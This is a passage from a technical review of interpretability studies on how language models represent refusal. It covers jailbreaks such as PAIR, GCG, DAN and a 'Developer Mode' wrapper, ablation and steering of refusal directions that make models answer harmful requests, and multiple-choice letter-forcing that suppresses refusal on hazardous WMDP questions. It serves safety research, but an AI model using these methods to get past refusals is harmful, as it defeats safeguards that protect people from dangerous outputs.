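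The heads' activity doesn't support a single mechanism either. He et al. say that all the attacks suppress the refusal head, but on Llama-2 7B, PAIR and GCG left the head's activity at 0.9997 of its level on plain harmful requests. DeepInception reduced it to about 0.10 of that level.

### Where the disagreement comes from

The studies differ in most of the choices that could affect a harm reading:

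| | Zhao and colleagues | *HARC* | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token for harm | Last of the instruction | Last of the instruction | Last of the prompt |
| Layers emphasised | Middle | 27 of 32 | First 10 and last 10 |
| Contrast | Harmful and harmless, checked on exceptions | AdvBench and UltraChat | AdvBench and harmless rewrites |
| Attacks | Suffixes, templates, persuasion | DAN, PAIR, CodeAttack | Seven, including PAIR and GCG |

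Token position probably explains the most. He et al. measure harm at the end of the prompt, where Zhao et al. found that activations track the model's response. If activations that look safe at that token mean only that the model is about to comply, successful jailbreaks should look safe there whether or not the model represents the request as harmful. But the instruction token isn't a reliable alternative, because many jailbreak wrappers put text after the request.

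The broadest claim in *JailbreakLens* depends on the choice of layer, because the nearly universal "safe" readings come from the layers where the probes were least reliable. Without those layers, He and colleagues' results show differences between attacks, as *HARC* does.

The rewrites by He and colleagues control for topic better than AdvBench and UltraChat do, but neither training contrast separates harm from refusal, so the difference between them matters less to the dispute than it might seem. Zhao and colleagues have the best check on that separation, although it covers only plain requests.

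Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between attacks. Persuasion leaves a harmful request readable, while code and encryption can obscure it, so some attacks may hide the harm from the model and others may block refusal. CodeAttack and CodeChameleon both looked safe in internal readings at the end of the prompt, though in different studies and on different models. But each study chose its own attacks for these readings, and PAIR is the only attack for which both *HARC* and He and colleagues report them.

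### A comparison that would decide it

A decisive experiment would present the same harmful and harmless requests both plain and in every wrapper, then split the harmful and the harmless requests by whether the model refused. Researchers could then use the four-group formulas to compute harm and refusal directions within each wrapper that has enough exceptions. They could average activations over the words of the request, so that the harm measurement wouldn't depend on which text comes last in the wrapped prompt. Encoded requests would need separate treatment, since their tokens don't match those of the plain version.

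The next step would be to intervene. For each harmful request that succeeds only in a wrapper, the researchers would restore the activation's component along one direction to its value in the plain version, then see whether the model refuses. If harm normally leads to refusal, the two explanations predict different results:

| Component restored | If the wrapper hides harm | If it only blocks refusal |
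|---|---|---|
| Harm | Refusal returns | The jailbreak still works |
| Refusal | Refusal returns | Refusal returns |

Only restoring the harm component can distinguish between the two explanations. Restoring the refusal component should make the model refuse under either one, so successful steering along a refusal direction has not resolved the dispute. The harm component would have to be restored before the layers where the model uses its judgement of harm to decide whether to refuse, so researchers should repeat the experiment across layers. They should also restore the component in harmless requests in the same wrapper, using the values from those requests without the wrapper. If the model then refused the harmless requests too, the intervention would be causing refusals for some reason other than the harm in the request.

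Based on the readings in *HARC* for Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the harm signal should bring back refusal under PAIR, where the refusal direction was already active, but should do little under DAN, where that signal was still present.

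## Comparing different kinds of refusal

A chat model may decline a request because it classifies the request as harmful, lacks the information to answer, or cannot perform the task, such as transcribing a recording. Research on refusal directions mostly covers refusals of harmful requests. If the other kinds of refusal work the same way, the refusal direction represents declining in general, and restoring it in a jailbroken model is weak evidence about how that model represents harm. If each kind works differently, a jailbreak that suppresses one might not affect the others.

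Researchers can find at least some internal causes of refusals for lack of knowledge without using harmful prompts. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, or latents, from a large learned set. In Gemma 2 2B, one latent was active almost only on names the model didn't recognise. Strengthening it made the chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown people, films, cities and songs, and removing it made refusals much rarer. Ferrando and colleagues didn't test harmful requests, so their results don't show whether refusals of those requests share anything with refusals for lack of knowledge.

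Two 2026 papers directly compare different kinds of refusal. One measures many kinds against the same harmless prompts, and the other measures two kinds, each against its own closely matched harmless prompts.

### Eleven categories and one harmless pool

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad and colleagues) takes 11 categories of request from four public datasets:

| Dataset | Categories |
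|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | General safety |
| SorryBench | Hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice |
| CoCoNot | Safety concerns, unsupported tasks, incomplete requests, questions with no determinate answer, questions that treat the model as a person |
| XSTest | Over-refusal |

For each category, the researchers computed a direction as the difference of means between 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones. The harmless prompts came from XSTest for the XSTest category and from WildGuardMix for the other ten. The XSTest category's name is misleading because its direction is the difference between XSTest's unsafe and safe prompts, not a direction for refusing harmless requests.

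Let a₁ and a₂ be the average activations for two categories and b the average for the harmless pool. The two directions differ by

(a₁ − b) − (a₂ − b) = a₁ − a₂

Each direction is computed by subtracting the same average over harmless prompts, so any difference between the directions must come from the prompts that the model should decline. But those prompts differ in topic, wording and source as well as in the reason for declining. Subtracting a shared average also makes the directions look more alike. As with jailbreak vectors, if two categories are as far from each other as each is from the harmless average, their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

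The researchers describe cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical on Gemma 2 9B, which is about what the shared pool alone could produce. The variation around those values is more informative. The 55 cosines range from −0.06 to 0.92, and safety categories mostly resemble one another more than they resemble the categories for missing information or ability. Sampling error can't explain these differences, because directions from separate samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95.

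The source of the prompts may explain some of it. The general safety direction has WildGuardMix prompts on both sides, whereas each SorryBench or CoCoNot direction also includes whatever distinguishes that dataset from WildGuardMix. Averaging the published cosines between safety or policy directions and the four non-safety CoCoNot directions gives:

| Direction | Average cosine with the four non-safety directions |
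|---|---|
| General safety (WildGuardMix) | 0.24 |
| Four SorryBench categories | 0.48 |
| Safety concerns (CoCoNot) | 0.64 |

The direction for CoCoNot's safety concerns is much closer on average to the other CoCoNot directions than the general safety direction is. The two averages should have been similar if only the reason for refusing mattered, so the difference suggests that dataset style contributes, although the two sets of safety requests may also differ in content. Dataset isn't the whole explanation, because the CoCoNot safety direction is even closer to the SorryBench directions.

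### How much topic explains

The researchers checked whether topic could explain the differences. They had a language model label the topic of every prompt that should be declined, without telling it the prompt's category, and sorted the labels into 18 domains. The largest, violence and weapons, covered 12% of the prompts. Politics and law appeared in all 11 categories, and technology and health in ten each. The researchers concluded that topic alone can't explain the differences.

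The check shows that the categories overlap in topic, but a difference of means depends on the proportion of each topic. If health made up 40% of one category and 5% of another, health would still contribute to the difference between their directions. The researchers also didn't label the harmless pool, so the analysis can't show how much each direction reflects a difference in topic from that pool.

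In a second test, a language model rewrote the prompts used to build a direction, keeping their topic but inviting a different kind of refusal. The researchers rebuilt the direction from the new prompts, steered Gemma with it on 50 harmful prompts and recorded the reasons Gemma gave for refusing. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals citing its abilities or identity from 6 to 26. Three rewrites the other way, into safety prompts, raised safety-based refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33. The other two rewrites had no measurable effect.

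The starting figures come from the unsteered model, so the small rises to 30 or 33 could be an effect of steering towards refusal in general. Steering with the original directions would have been a better baseline. The rise from 6 to 26 is harder to explain this way, because safety directions normally make Gemma give safety reasons. This rise is good evidence that a direction can encode the reason for a refusal separately from the topic.

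### Similar under steering, uneven under ablation

Although the directions differ, steering along them had similar effects, and the researchers compare them to a single control knob. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and the model normally refused half of each group and answered the other half. In the main results for Gemma, every direction raised refusal to at least 92% on harmful prompts and 93% on harmless ones. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a much weaker effect.

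It is hard to see how the directions differ when a model refuses nearly everything. At about a third of the main steering strength, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of the harmless prompts, depending on the direction. There is still some support for the idea of a single knob. At a strength of 30, the crime direction led Gemma to refuse 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person needed a strength of 60 to produce almost the same rates, 100% and 66%. That would make sense if both directions point partly along a common one and the second is less aligned with it, so it needs a higher strength.

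The directions did change how Gemma refused. Steering along the direction for unsupported tasks made it cite its limits as an AI in all 25 test responses, while the crime direction made it cite safety in 88%. The effect was less consistent on the other models. On both Llama and Qwen, the direction for questions that treat the model as a person most often produced safety refusals.

Ablation gave less uniform results. On Gemma, ablating any one category's direction stopped at most 14% of refusals across a mixed set of prompts, while on Qwen the figure ranged from about 1% to more than 70%. Ablating a direction described as a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model. The researchers take this as evidence that the categories share a core.

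The appendix makes that evidence look weaker. Directions that drew equally on all the categories stopped only 35% to 46% of refusals on average, and on Qwen the figure ranged from 17% to 64% depending on which prompts were sampled. The higher figures in the main table match directions built from other selections of prompts. Even of two directions built from WildGuardMix safety prompts, one stopped 2% of Gemma's refusals and the other 76%. Attributing the uneven results to the category of refusal would therefore require repeating the experiment on many samples from each category.

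A better test for a shared component is to ablate one safety direction and measure each category separately. Before ablation, Gemma refused all of the test prompts that it should decline. After ablation, it refused 0% to 15% of them in the safety and policy categories, and 34% to 45% in the four non-safety categories. More than half of the non-safety refusals therefore depended on a direction found using safety prompts, and the rest evidently relied on something else.

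The researchers also looked for shared latents by ranking them, for each category, by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. In a middle layer of Gemma, 893 of the top 1,000 were the same for all 11 categories. This overlap may be inflated, because few latents are active at any one token. If fewer than 1,000 distinguished the two groups, tied latents would fill the rest of each list, and they might be the same ones every time.

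Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, report a related overlap in Llama 3 8B, where some attention heads contribute to both false answers and refusals. Interventions that made the model more truthful also made it refuse fewer harmful requests. They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, so the overlap may partly reflect caution about sensitive subjects, as may the refusal direction's effect on that test.

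Refusing on instruction seems to depend less on the safety direction than refusing harmful requests does. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B to refuse every request, then asked harmless questions. Ablating a safety direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests but had little effect on instructed refusals. This resembles the earlier finding that a system prompt can keep some models from giving harmful answers after ablation.

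### Harmless requests that models refuse

An appendix to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares refusals of harmful and harmless requests. As in the earlier four-group notation, A is refused harmful requests, C is refused harmless ones and D is answered harmless ones. On Gemma, A − D and C − D had an average cosine similarity of about 0.10. This is strikingly low, because subtracting D from both would tend to make them similar. It conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refused harmless requests resemble refused harmful ones near the start of the answer.

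The low cosine may depend on which harmless requests the model refused. When the researchers recomputed C − D from XSTest, the new direction had a cosine of only 0.15 with the original C − D, but 0.53 with the original A − D. The direction for refusing harmless requests therefore differed between the two datasets, though the XSTest version used only 23 refused prompts. Alarming vocabulary could be part of the reason, as it was in the similar result that Kwon withdrew.

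Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found a higher cosine of 0.41 on Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model legitimate tasks involving sensitive text, such as translating a violent question or classifying its sentiment, and studied the cases it refused. The direction for these refusals varied by task. In the middle layers, refused prompts lay near answered prompts for the same task rather than in a separate region for refusals. Ablating the harmful-refusal direction reduced refusals of harmful requests more than refusals of these harmless tasks.

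Comparing within a task is an improvement because the instruction stays the same while the text varies. A probe separated the two kinds of refusal perfectly from the early layers, but Maskey and colleagues warn that it may have learned surface differences, since the prompts came from different datasets. To find out whether safety refusals and other refusals share a mechanism, researchers need prompts that differ in little besides the reason for refusing.

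### Matched sets of four

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* builds such prompts in sets of four. Each set has one question to refuse for lack of knowledge, one to refuse on safety grounds, and an answerable control for each. In the researchers' worked example, all four begin "How can I find the phone number for":

| Prompt | Ending | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
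| Knowledge refusal | the character Zane Carter from the novel 'The Lost City' | The number doesn't exist |
| Safety refusal | Sarah Johnson, who lives in my apartment building | The number is private |
| Knowledge control | the Library of Congress | None |
| Safety control | my apartment building's management office | None |

GPT-4o-mini wrote 600 pairs of refusal questions from templates covering 20 topics. A rule-based filter kept 475, and GPT-5, as judge, accepted 384 of those. GPT-4o-mini then wrote the controls by changing the refusal questions as little as possible. Automated checks required each control to open the same way as its refusal question, keep the key terms and be likely to receive a verifiable answer. The two questions also needed a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.5, meaning that at least half of the distinct words across the two appeared in both.

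These checks left 269 sets. The researchers then ran them on three chat models and on versions of those models with extra refusal training. They kept the 213 sets in which all six models refused both refusal questions and answered both controls.

The word-overlap rule is fairly strict for short questions. The two questions in the example's knowledge pair share eight of their 18 distinct words, a similarity of 0.44, so the pair would fail. A pair that passes can still contain a confound. The instructions for writing controls favoured public institutions and official contacts for both kinds of refusal. In the example, both refusal questions name an individual and both controls name an organisation. If many sets follow this pattern, the two refusal directions could look similar partly because both contrast individuals with organisations.

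### Shared and separate components

The researchers computed one direction from the knowledge questions minus their controls and another from the safety questions minus theirs. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model. On Gemma 2 9B it was 0.71. The 11-category study compared safety or policy categories with non-safety ones on the same model, and 0.71 is near the top of the range it found. Matching may have removed differences in topic and dataset that made the directions in that study less similar. The studies also chose their layers differently and used different kinds of non-safety refusal, which could explain part of the difference.

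The researchers then split each direction, scaled to length 1, into a shared part and a remainder. The shared part lies along the line midway between the two directions. If their cosine is c, the lengths are

shared = √((1 + c)/2)

remainder = √((1 − c)/2)

A cosine of 0.79 gives a shared part of length 0.95 and a differing part of length 0.32, and a cosine of 0.70 gives lengths of 0.92 and 0.39. These match the reported ranges, so the split adds no evidence beyond the cosine. The shared lengths can also make the directions seem more similar than they are, since even two perpendicular directions would have shared parts of length 0.71.

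Probes provide some separate evidence. A probe trained on the safety questions and their controls classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, about the same accuracy as on held-out safety prompts. A probe trained on the knowledge prompts classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly. The researchers infer that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. The knowledge probe might instead have learned to recognise invented names, which would work well on knowledge questions and hardly at all on safety questions.

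The researchers propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. In the final layers, the shared direction favours words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two directions separates words about available information from words about law and privacy. But the probes differ in how well they transfer from the early layers onward, so some information about the reason must be present long before the final ones. The late separation may partly reflect the words the model is about to write.

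The behavioural filter also limits what the shared component can show. Every model refused every refusal question and answered every control, and the researchers read activations just before the response. As with the jailbreak vectors, the two kinds of refusal may therefore look alike at that point only because the outcome is the same. Adding the directions to control questions increased refusals, strongly on Llama and weakly on Gemma, so the directions can influence refusal. Ablating the shared component and measuring both kinds of refusal would better test whether both depend on it.

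### The cost of matching

Closely matching the prompts can produce a direction that has very little effect on refusal. Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, found that in one small model, directions from topic-matched prompts had almost no effect on refusal, while directions from unmatched prompts had a large effect. The experiment used only ten harmful test prompts per setting, and the directions from the matched sets of four did increase refusals, so the result doesn't hold everywhere.

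Let H be the average activation for harmful prompts, M for harmless prompts on the same topics and U for unrelated harmless prompts. The unmatched direction is the matched one plus a difference in topic:

H − U = (H − M) + (M − U)

In the two-coordinate example from the start, this is (4, 4) = (4, 0) + (0, 4). If H − U affects refusal and H − M doesn't, the model may be refusing partly because of the topic. Matching would then remove one of the causes of refusal, M − U, along with the confounds. Harmless questions about a dangerous subject may also produce some of the same signal as harmful ones, so subtracting M would remove part of what researchers want to study.

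Another possibility is that H − M points roughly the right way but is too small to estimate well. If a direction's true length is L and sampling adds a random error of length E, two independent estimates will have a cosine of about L²/(L² + E²). For the general safety direction, separate samples of 32 prompts per group gave an average cosine of 0.98, so E² was about 2% of L². If matching made the difference five times shorter and left the error unchanged, the expected cosine would be 1/(1 + 25 × 0.02), or 0.67. Good pairs should reduce the error too, but perhaps by less than they shorten the difference.

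A matched direction that has no effect is poor evidence that harm plays no part in refusal, because the intervention may have been too weak or inaccurate to test the idea. An unmatched direction is strong enough for the test, but its effect doesn't show that harm is the cause.

The choice of response can matter as much as the choice of prompt. Wang, Miehling and colleagues removed topic differences by comparing a refusal with a helpful answer to the same harmless question. Ablating up to five directions from this contrast did not reliably control refusal. Ablation was ineffective on Llama, and on Qwen it made the text less coherent. However, they read the activations at the end of the response, so the directions may represent having just refused, which isn't necessarily what makes a model refuse.

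Adding M − U alone to unrelated harmless prompts would help distinguish the explanations. If the model began to refuse, topic would be part of what the unmatched direction controls. If it didn't, and adding H − M at the same length also had no effect, researchers would need to check whether new samples of prompts gave a similar H − M before drawing any conclusion about harm.

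## Changing only the format, a few words or the model's reasoning

Even a well-matched pair of harmful and harmless questions differs in what the user wants to know. Researchers can keep more constant by changing only the format of the answer, swapping a single word, or keeping the whole prompt and comparing different runs of the model's reasoning. These comparisons have few possible confounds, but they suit only certain kinds of prompt.

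### The same question with and without options

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The researchers made an open-ended version by deleting the four answer options and rewording any question that depended on them. About 77% of the questions needed no rewording.

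They sampled ten open-ended answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B and eight from Qwen3-8B, then searched them for refusal phrases. Llama refused in 3,713 of 36,680 answers (10%) and Qwen in 375 of 29,344 (1.3%). With the multiple-choice prompt, refusals almost disappeared, even on questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form. Llama chose the right letter about as often on those questions as on ones it never refused, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain its refusals.

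The researchers then measured how closely Llama's activations at layer 11 aligned with a refusal direction. The WMDP rows below cover questions that Llama refused in at least six of its ten open-ended answers.

| Prompts | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless reference | 0.03 |
| WMDP, multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| WMDP, open-ended | 0.11–0.12 |
| Harmful reference | 0.34 |

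Harmless prompts already score 0.03, and measured from that baseline, the multiple-choice prompt removes about nine-tenths of the signal, which is more than the threefold suppression the paper describes. But the open-ended questions score only about a quarter of the way from the harmless reference to the harmful one, even though Llama refuses them most of the time. The direction comes from general BeaverTails prompts and may miss part of what makes the model refuse technical questions.

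The two versions differ in their system prompts as well as their options. The multiple-choice prompt tells the model to output only a letter, while the open-ended one tells it to answer as accurately as possible. To separate the effects of these changes, the researchers took 154 questions that Llama mostly refused when open-ended and answered correctly as multiple choice. They kept the question and options fixed and varied the instructions. They measured refusal by the probability that the reply begins with "I", which opens 99.5% of Llama's refusals and 1.7% of its other answers.

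With no instructions, that probability was about 0.5. Telling the model that this was a multiple-choice question left it between 0.34 and 0.52. An instruction to reply with only a letter cut it to about 0.05, in all three wordings tried and in either the system prompt or the user's message. The letter-only instruction therefore matters far more than the options do. It resembles a forced opening because it dictates how the answer begins. A single letter also reveals less than an explanation, so the instruction may make the request milder as well as harder to refuse. Asking the open-ended questions with a one-word limit would help separate these effects.

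The paper's causal test is less convincing. Ablating the ten attention heads that most favoured the answer letters lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised that of "I" from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads in the same layers changed little. The researchers conclude that choosing a letter competes with refusing. But the heads are in layers 24 to 31, so they can't have caused the difference at layer 11. They also add directly to the letters' scores, so removing them makes every other opening word more likely, including "I".

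On Qwen, the letter-only instruction had a similar effect on the first word, but the internal results were weak. The cosines were near zero in both formats, with only 67 refused questions to compare. Ablating the heads did not bring refusal back.

### How activation patching works

When two prompts differ in only one word, researchers can trace where in the model that word makes a difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure. Applied to refusal, it has five steps:

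1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a request to make a bomb and a request to make a cake.
2. Run the model on the bomb request and save its activations.
3. Run it on the cake request, but overwrite the activation at one layer and token with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the output moves towards a refusal.
5. Repeat for the other layers and tokens.

The choice of prompt pair determines what the experiment can find. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the model completes "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the same sentence in Italian shows where the model stores the language of the prompt, while patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where it stores the landmark. Neither pair can reveal components that behave the same way on both of its prompts.

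The third step needs prompts whose tokens line up. If both prompts have eight tokens and differ only at the fifth, the activation at the sixth token of one can replace the activation at the sixth token of the other. If the harmful word takes two tokens and the harmless word takes one, every later token shifts by one place. The patch would then change the word or position as well as making the intended change.

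Patching an activation from the harmful run into the harmless one tests whether it is sufficient to cause refusal. Patching the other way tests whether it is necessary. The results can differ. If a model refuses only when two internal signals are both present, copying just one into the harmless run doesn't cause refusal, but removing either from the harmful run stops it. If either signal is enough by itself, copying one causes refusal, but removing only one doesn't stop it.

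A successful patch can also mislead researchers about where a computation takes place. An activation at layer 15 carries the results of the 14 layers before it, so patching it may copy over a decision that was computed in those earlier layers.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the interpretation of a patching experiment could depend on the measure used and on how the second prompt was constructed. For refusal, a common measure compares the scores of likely first words. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses the gap between the scores of the most probable refusal token and the most probable compliance token, scaled so that 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it fully reproduced the other prompt's behaviour.

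### Where a harmful word takes effect

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) patched activations from harmful requests into harmless ones that differed by a single word. They began with a pair of requests on Qwen2.5-3B, one about a bomb and one about a cake, and overwrote the activations in three adjacent layers at a time. They measured how strongly the patched model predicted "I'm sorry" and recorded whether it wrote a complete refusal. They needed the second measure because some patches made the model write "I'm happy" instead.

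Patching tokens before the changed word had no effect because their activations are identical in both prompts. Patching the word itself worked even in early layers, since this effectively puts "bomb" into the request. Patching the next token was more informative, because it had no effect in early layers but the strongest effect of all in the middle layers. The effect then weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last one. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern across 40 pairs aligned by the changed word.

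Hu and colleagues compared patching at the token after the harmful word with patching at the last token, using 160 pairs. On Llama-3.2-3B, patching the token after the harmful word produced refusals in over 60% of cases at the best layer, against about 30% for the last token. With a window of six tokens, however, the last position produced slightly more refusals. They attribute this to short prompts, where the wider window also reaches the token after the harmful word.

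They conclude that the model constructs its refusal just after the harmful word and that the end of the prompt holds a weaker version of it. The patches show that the token after the harmful word contains enough information to cause a refusal, but that information could be the meaning of the request instead of a decision about it. In the bomb example, that token is the question mark, which is also the last token of the instruction. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the instruction grouped requests by harmfulness, not by whether the model refused.

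Counting only complete refusals may also understate the effect of patching the last token. A patch there can change the first word of the reply, but the model can still draw on the unpatched request for a cake when it generates each later word. That could explain how a reply starts like a refusal and becomes "I'm happy". Patching in the opposite direction would show whether the model needs the activation after the harmful word to refuse the harmful request. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only sufficiency.

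They also built SALO, a detector that reads middle-layer activations at every token, and trained it without the jailbreaks used to test it. On Llama-3.1-8B, with a cutoff that allowed 10% false alarms on XSTest, SALO caught 85.4% of GCG prompts, while a refusal direction read at the last token caught 0.4%. The last-token direction was a poor detector even without a suffix, catching only 13% of plain harmful requests at the same cutoff, so this gap is weak evidence that the adversarial suffix suppresses refusal only at the end of the prompt. An ordinary probe, which caught 64.2% of the GCG prompts, is a fairer comparison.

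### The fewest changes that restore one refusal

LOCA, the method Kumar and Ahuja use, repeats or skips a plain request's activations to align them with those of the jailbreak that wraps the request. If the plain request has ten tokens and the jailbreak has 200, each plain activation is matched to 20 positions in the jailbreak. The template tokens are the same in both prompts and match one to one.

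LOCA doesn't replace whole activations. It takes a direction v from a sparse autoencoder, scaled to length 1, and changes only the component along it:

h′ = h_jailbreak + ((h_plain − h_jailbreak) · v) v

The rest of the activation stays as it was. Each direction also has a rough interpretation, based on the text that activates it most.

LOCA estimates how much a change to each token along each direction would move the model's probabilities for the first word of its reply toward those for the plain request, which the model refused. It makes the most promising change, then recalculates the estimates and repeats, for up to 20 changes. Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on prompts from the crossed dataset of Kirch and colleagues, keeping only pairs where the plain request failed and the jailbreak succeeded.

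| Model | Layer by which refusal usually returned | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 6–8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36 | 9 |

For comparison, Kumar and Ahuja adapted two earlier methods, one by Lee and colleagues and one by Yeo and colleagues. Both average part of their calculation over all tokens and choose all 20 changes at once. Even with all 20, the methods usually failed to restore refusal. The main measures favor LOCA somewhat, because they are based on the first word of the response and LOCA selects changes that reproduce the first word of a refusal. But LOCA also did better when a classifier judged the complete responses to 50 jailbreaks on Llama.

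The first word of a reply does not always show whether the model refused. In 10% of the eligible Llama pairs, the successful jailbreak and the refusal began with the same word. For example, one wrapper asks for several pieces of writing numbered with Roman numerals, so the harmful reply starts with "I", as many refusals do. In such pairs, LOCA has little to correct, and its score may count a refusal that did not happen.

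Kumar and Ahuja study jailbreaks one at a time because averages can hide differences between techniques and between topics. Suppose a wrapper lowers only a harm signal, by 4, on requests about violence and only a refusal signal, by 4, on requests about hacking. With equal numbers of each, both signals drop by 2 on average, although neither topic shows that pattern.

The paper doesn't show how common such differences are. It examines one jailbreak closely, and its broader results are averages, such as the finding that LOCA mostly changes instruction tokens in early layers but tends to change template tokens and punctuation in middle layers. A more direct test of the argument would be to run LOCA on the same requests in several wrappers and check whether it picks similar directions for each technique or topic.

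Kumar and Ahuja examine a jailbreak that tells Llama to act in a "Developer Mode" and asks about acquiring firearms illegally. Two changes at layer 11 restored refusal. One strengthened a direction that normally responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened one that responds to requests for computer code. They infer that the Developer Mode wrapper suppressed the signal of harm and made the request resemble a harmless coding task.

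At layer 3, LOCA needed five changes, which are much harder to interpret. They involved directions associated with generic text, newsletters and website cookies, and descriptions of chemical companies. The last change strengthened a direction that responds to harmless questions, yet the model then refused. Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that they have probably misinterpreted that direction.

LOCA's results also call for caution because its search is so large. The autoencoder has more than 125,000 directions and the jailbreak has over 600 tokens, so LOCA chooses from tens of millions of possible changes at each step. A few of these may force the desired first word without reversing what the wrapper did. A useful control would be to count how many changes LOCA needs to force an unrelated first word.

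Matching the tokens at random also worked about as well as matching them in order. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens of a refused request carry similar safety information. If so, finding with LOCA that a particular change restores refusal doesn't show that the wrapper altered the corresponding word of the request.

### One prompt, several chains of thought

With reasoning models, researchers can keep the entire prompt fixed, because random sampling produces a different chain of thought each time. The early evidence came from a looser comparison, in which the prompts differed. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations*, the first version of *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) compared AdvBench requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had refused with others that it had answered. Ablating a direction taken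 from the first 150 reasoning tokens raised the average harmfulness of the model's answers from 0.01 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, while ablating one taken from the end of the prompt raised it only to 0.06. They concluded that this model decides whether to refuse during its reasoning.

The later version covers four models and 2,446 prompts, with up to five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain. The table shows the average standard deviation of the harmfulness scores.

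| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers after the same chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Holding the reasoning chain fixed roughly halved the variation on three models and almost eliminated it on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Some of that reduction would occur even if the reasoning had no influence. Suppose a prompt has five chains with five answers each, and 24 of the 25 answers score 0 while one scores 1. The standard deviation over all 25 answers is 0.20. Within chains, it is 0.40 for the chain containing the 1 and 0 for the other four, an average of 0.08. Shuffling the answers among the chains would show how much of the reduction occurs regardless of the reasoning.

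Individual prompts provide firmer evidence. For a request about identity theft, the DeepSeek Llama model gave ten answers after each of five reasoning chains. All ten answers scored 0 after three of the chains and 1 after the other two. This split would be extremely unlikely if the chain made no difference.

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the opening sentence of the reasoning alone could change the outcome. For a request to create a hoax website, they forced the DeepSeek Llama model to begin with one of four sentences and sampled 15 continuations of each. Two sentences described what the user was asking for, and the answers that followed averaged 0.00. The other two took up the task in the first person, and the answers averaged 0.60 and 0.77. The same sentences had a larger effect on the DeepSeek Qwen model. But this was one of the prompts where results varied most, so opening sentences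 probably matter less on a typical request. On GPT-OSS-20B, refusal developed more gradually over the course of the reasoning.

### Prompt-level and reasoning-level directions

Yamaguchi and colleagues built two contrast sets to compare what the prompt and the reasoning contribute. The prompt-level set compares prompts that a model nearly always refuses with prompts it nearly always answers, using activations from the end of the prompt. The reasoning-level set compares reasoning chains followed only by refusals with chains followed only by harmful answers, using activations averaged over the whole chain.

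They ablated each direction and tested the models on 24 prompts that all four had refused. The figures are average harmfulness scores.

| Model | Reasoning-level direction | Prompt-level direction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The reasoning-level direction was far more effective than the prompt-level direction on the DeepSeek Llama model, as the 2025 result would suggest, but slightly less effective on the other three. On GPT-OSS-20B, ablating the prompt-level direction also prevented the model from finishing 40% of its reasoning chains. Unfinished chains score 0, so the completed ones must have averaged about 0.94. The idea that refusal depends on the reasoning and hardly at all on the end of the prompt seems to have come from an unusual model.

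The reasoning-level set also doesn't fully control for the prompt. Some requests supply reasoning chains to both sides, but a request that the model always refuses supplies them only to the refusal side, so the groups may still differ in topic and severity. Using only prompts that produced both kinds of chain, and subtracting their averages within each prompt, would remove that difference. The two contrast sets also use different tokens, so the generally low cosine similarity between their directions may partly reflect token position.

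*Beyond a Single Direction* makes a more tightly controlled comparison. It uses the same DeepSeek Llama model and the same 100 harmful requests throughout, and varies only the steering and the chain of thought.

| Steering away from refusal | Chain of thought | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written under steering | 94% |
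| No | Written under steering | 48% |

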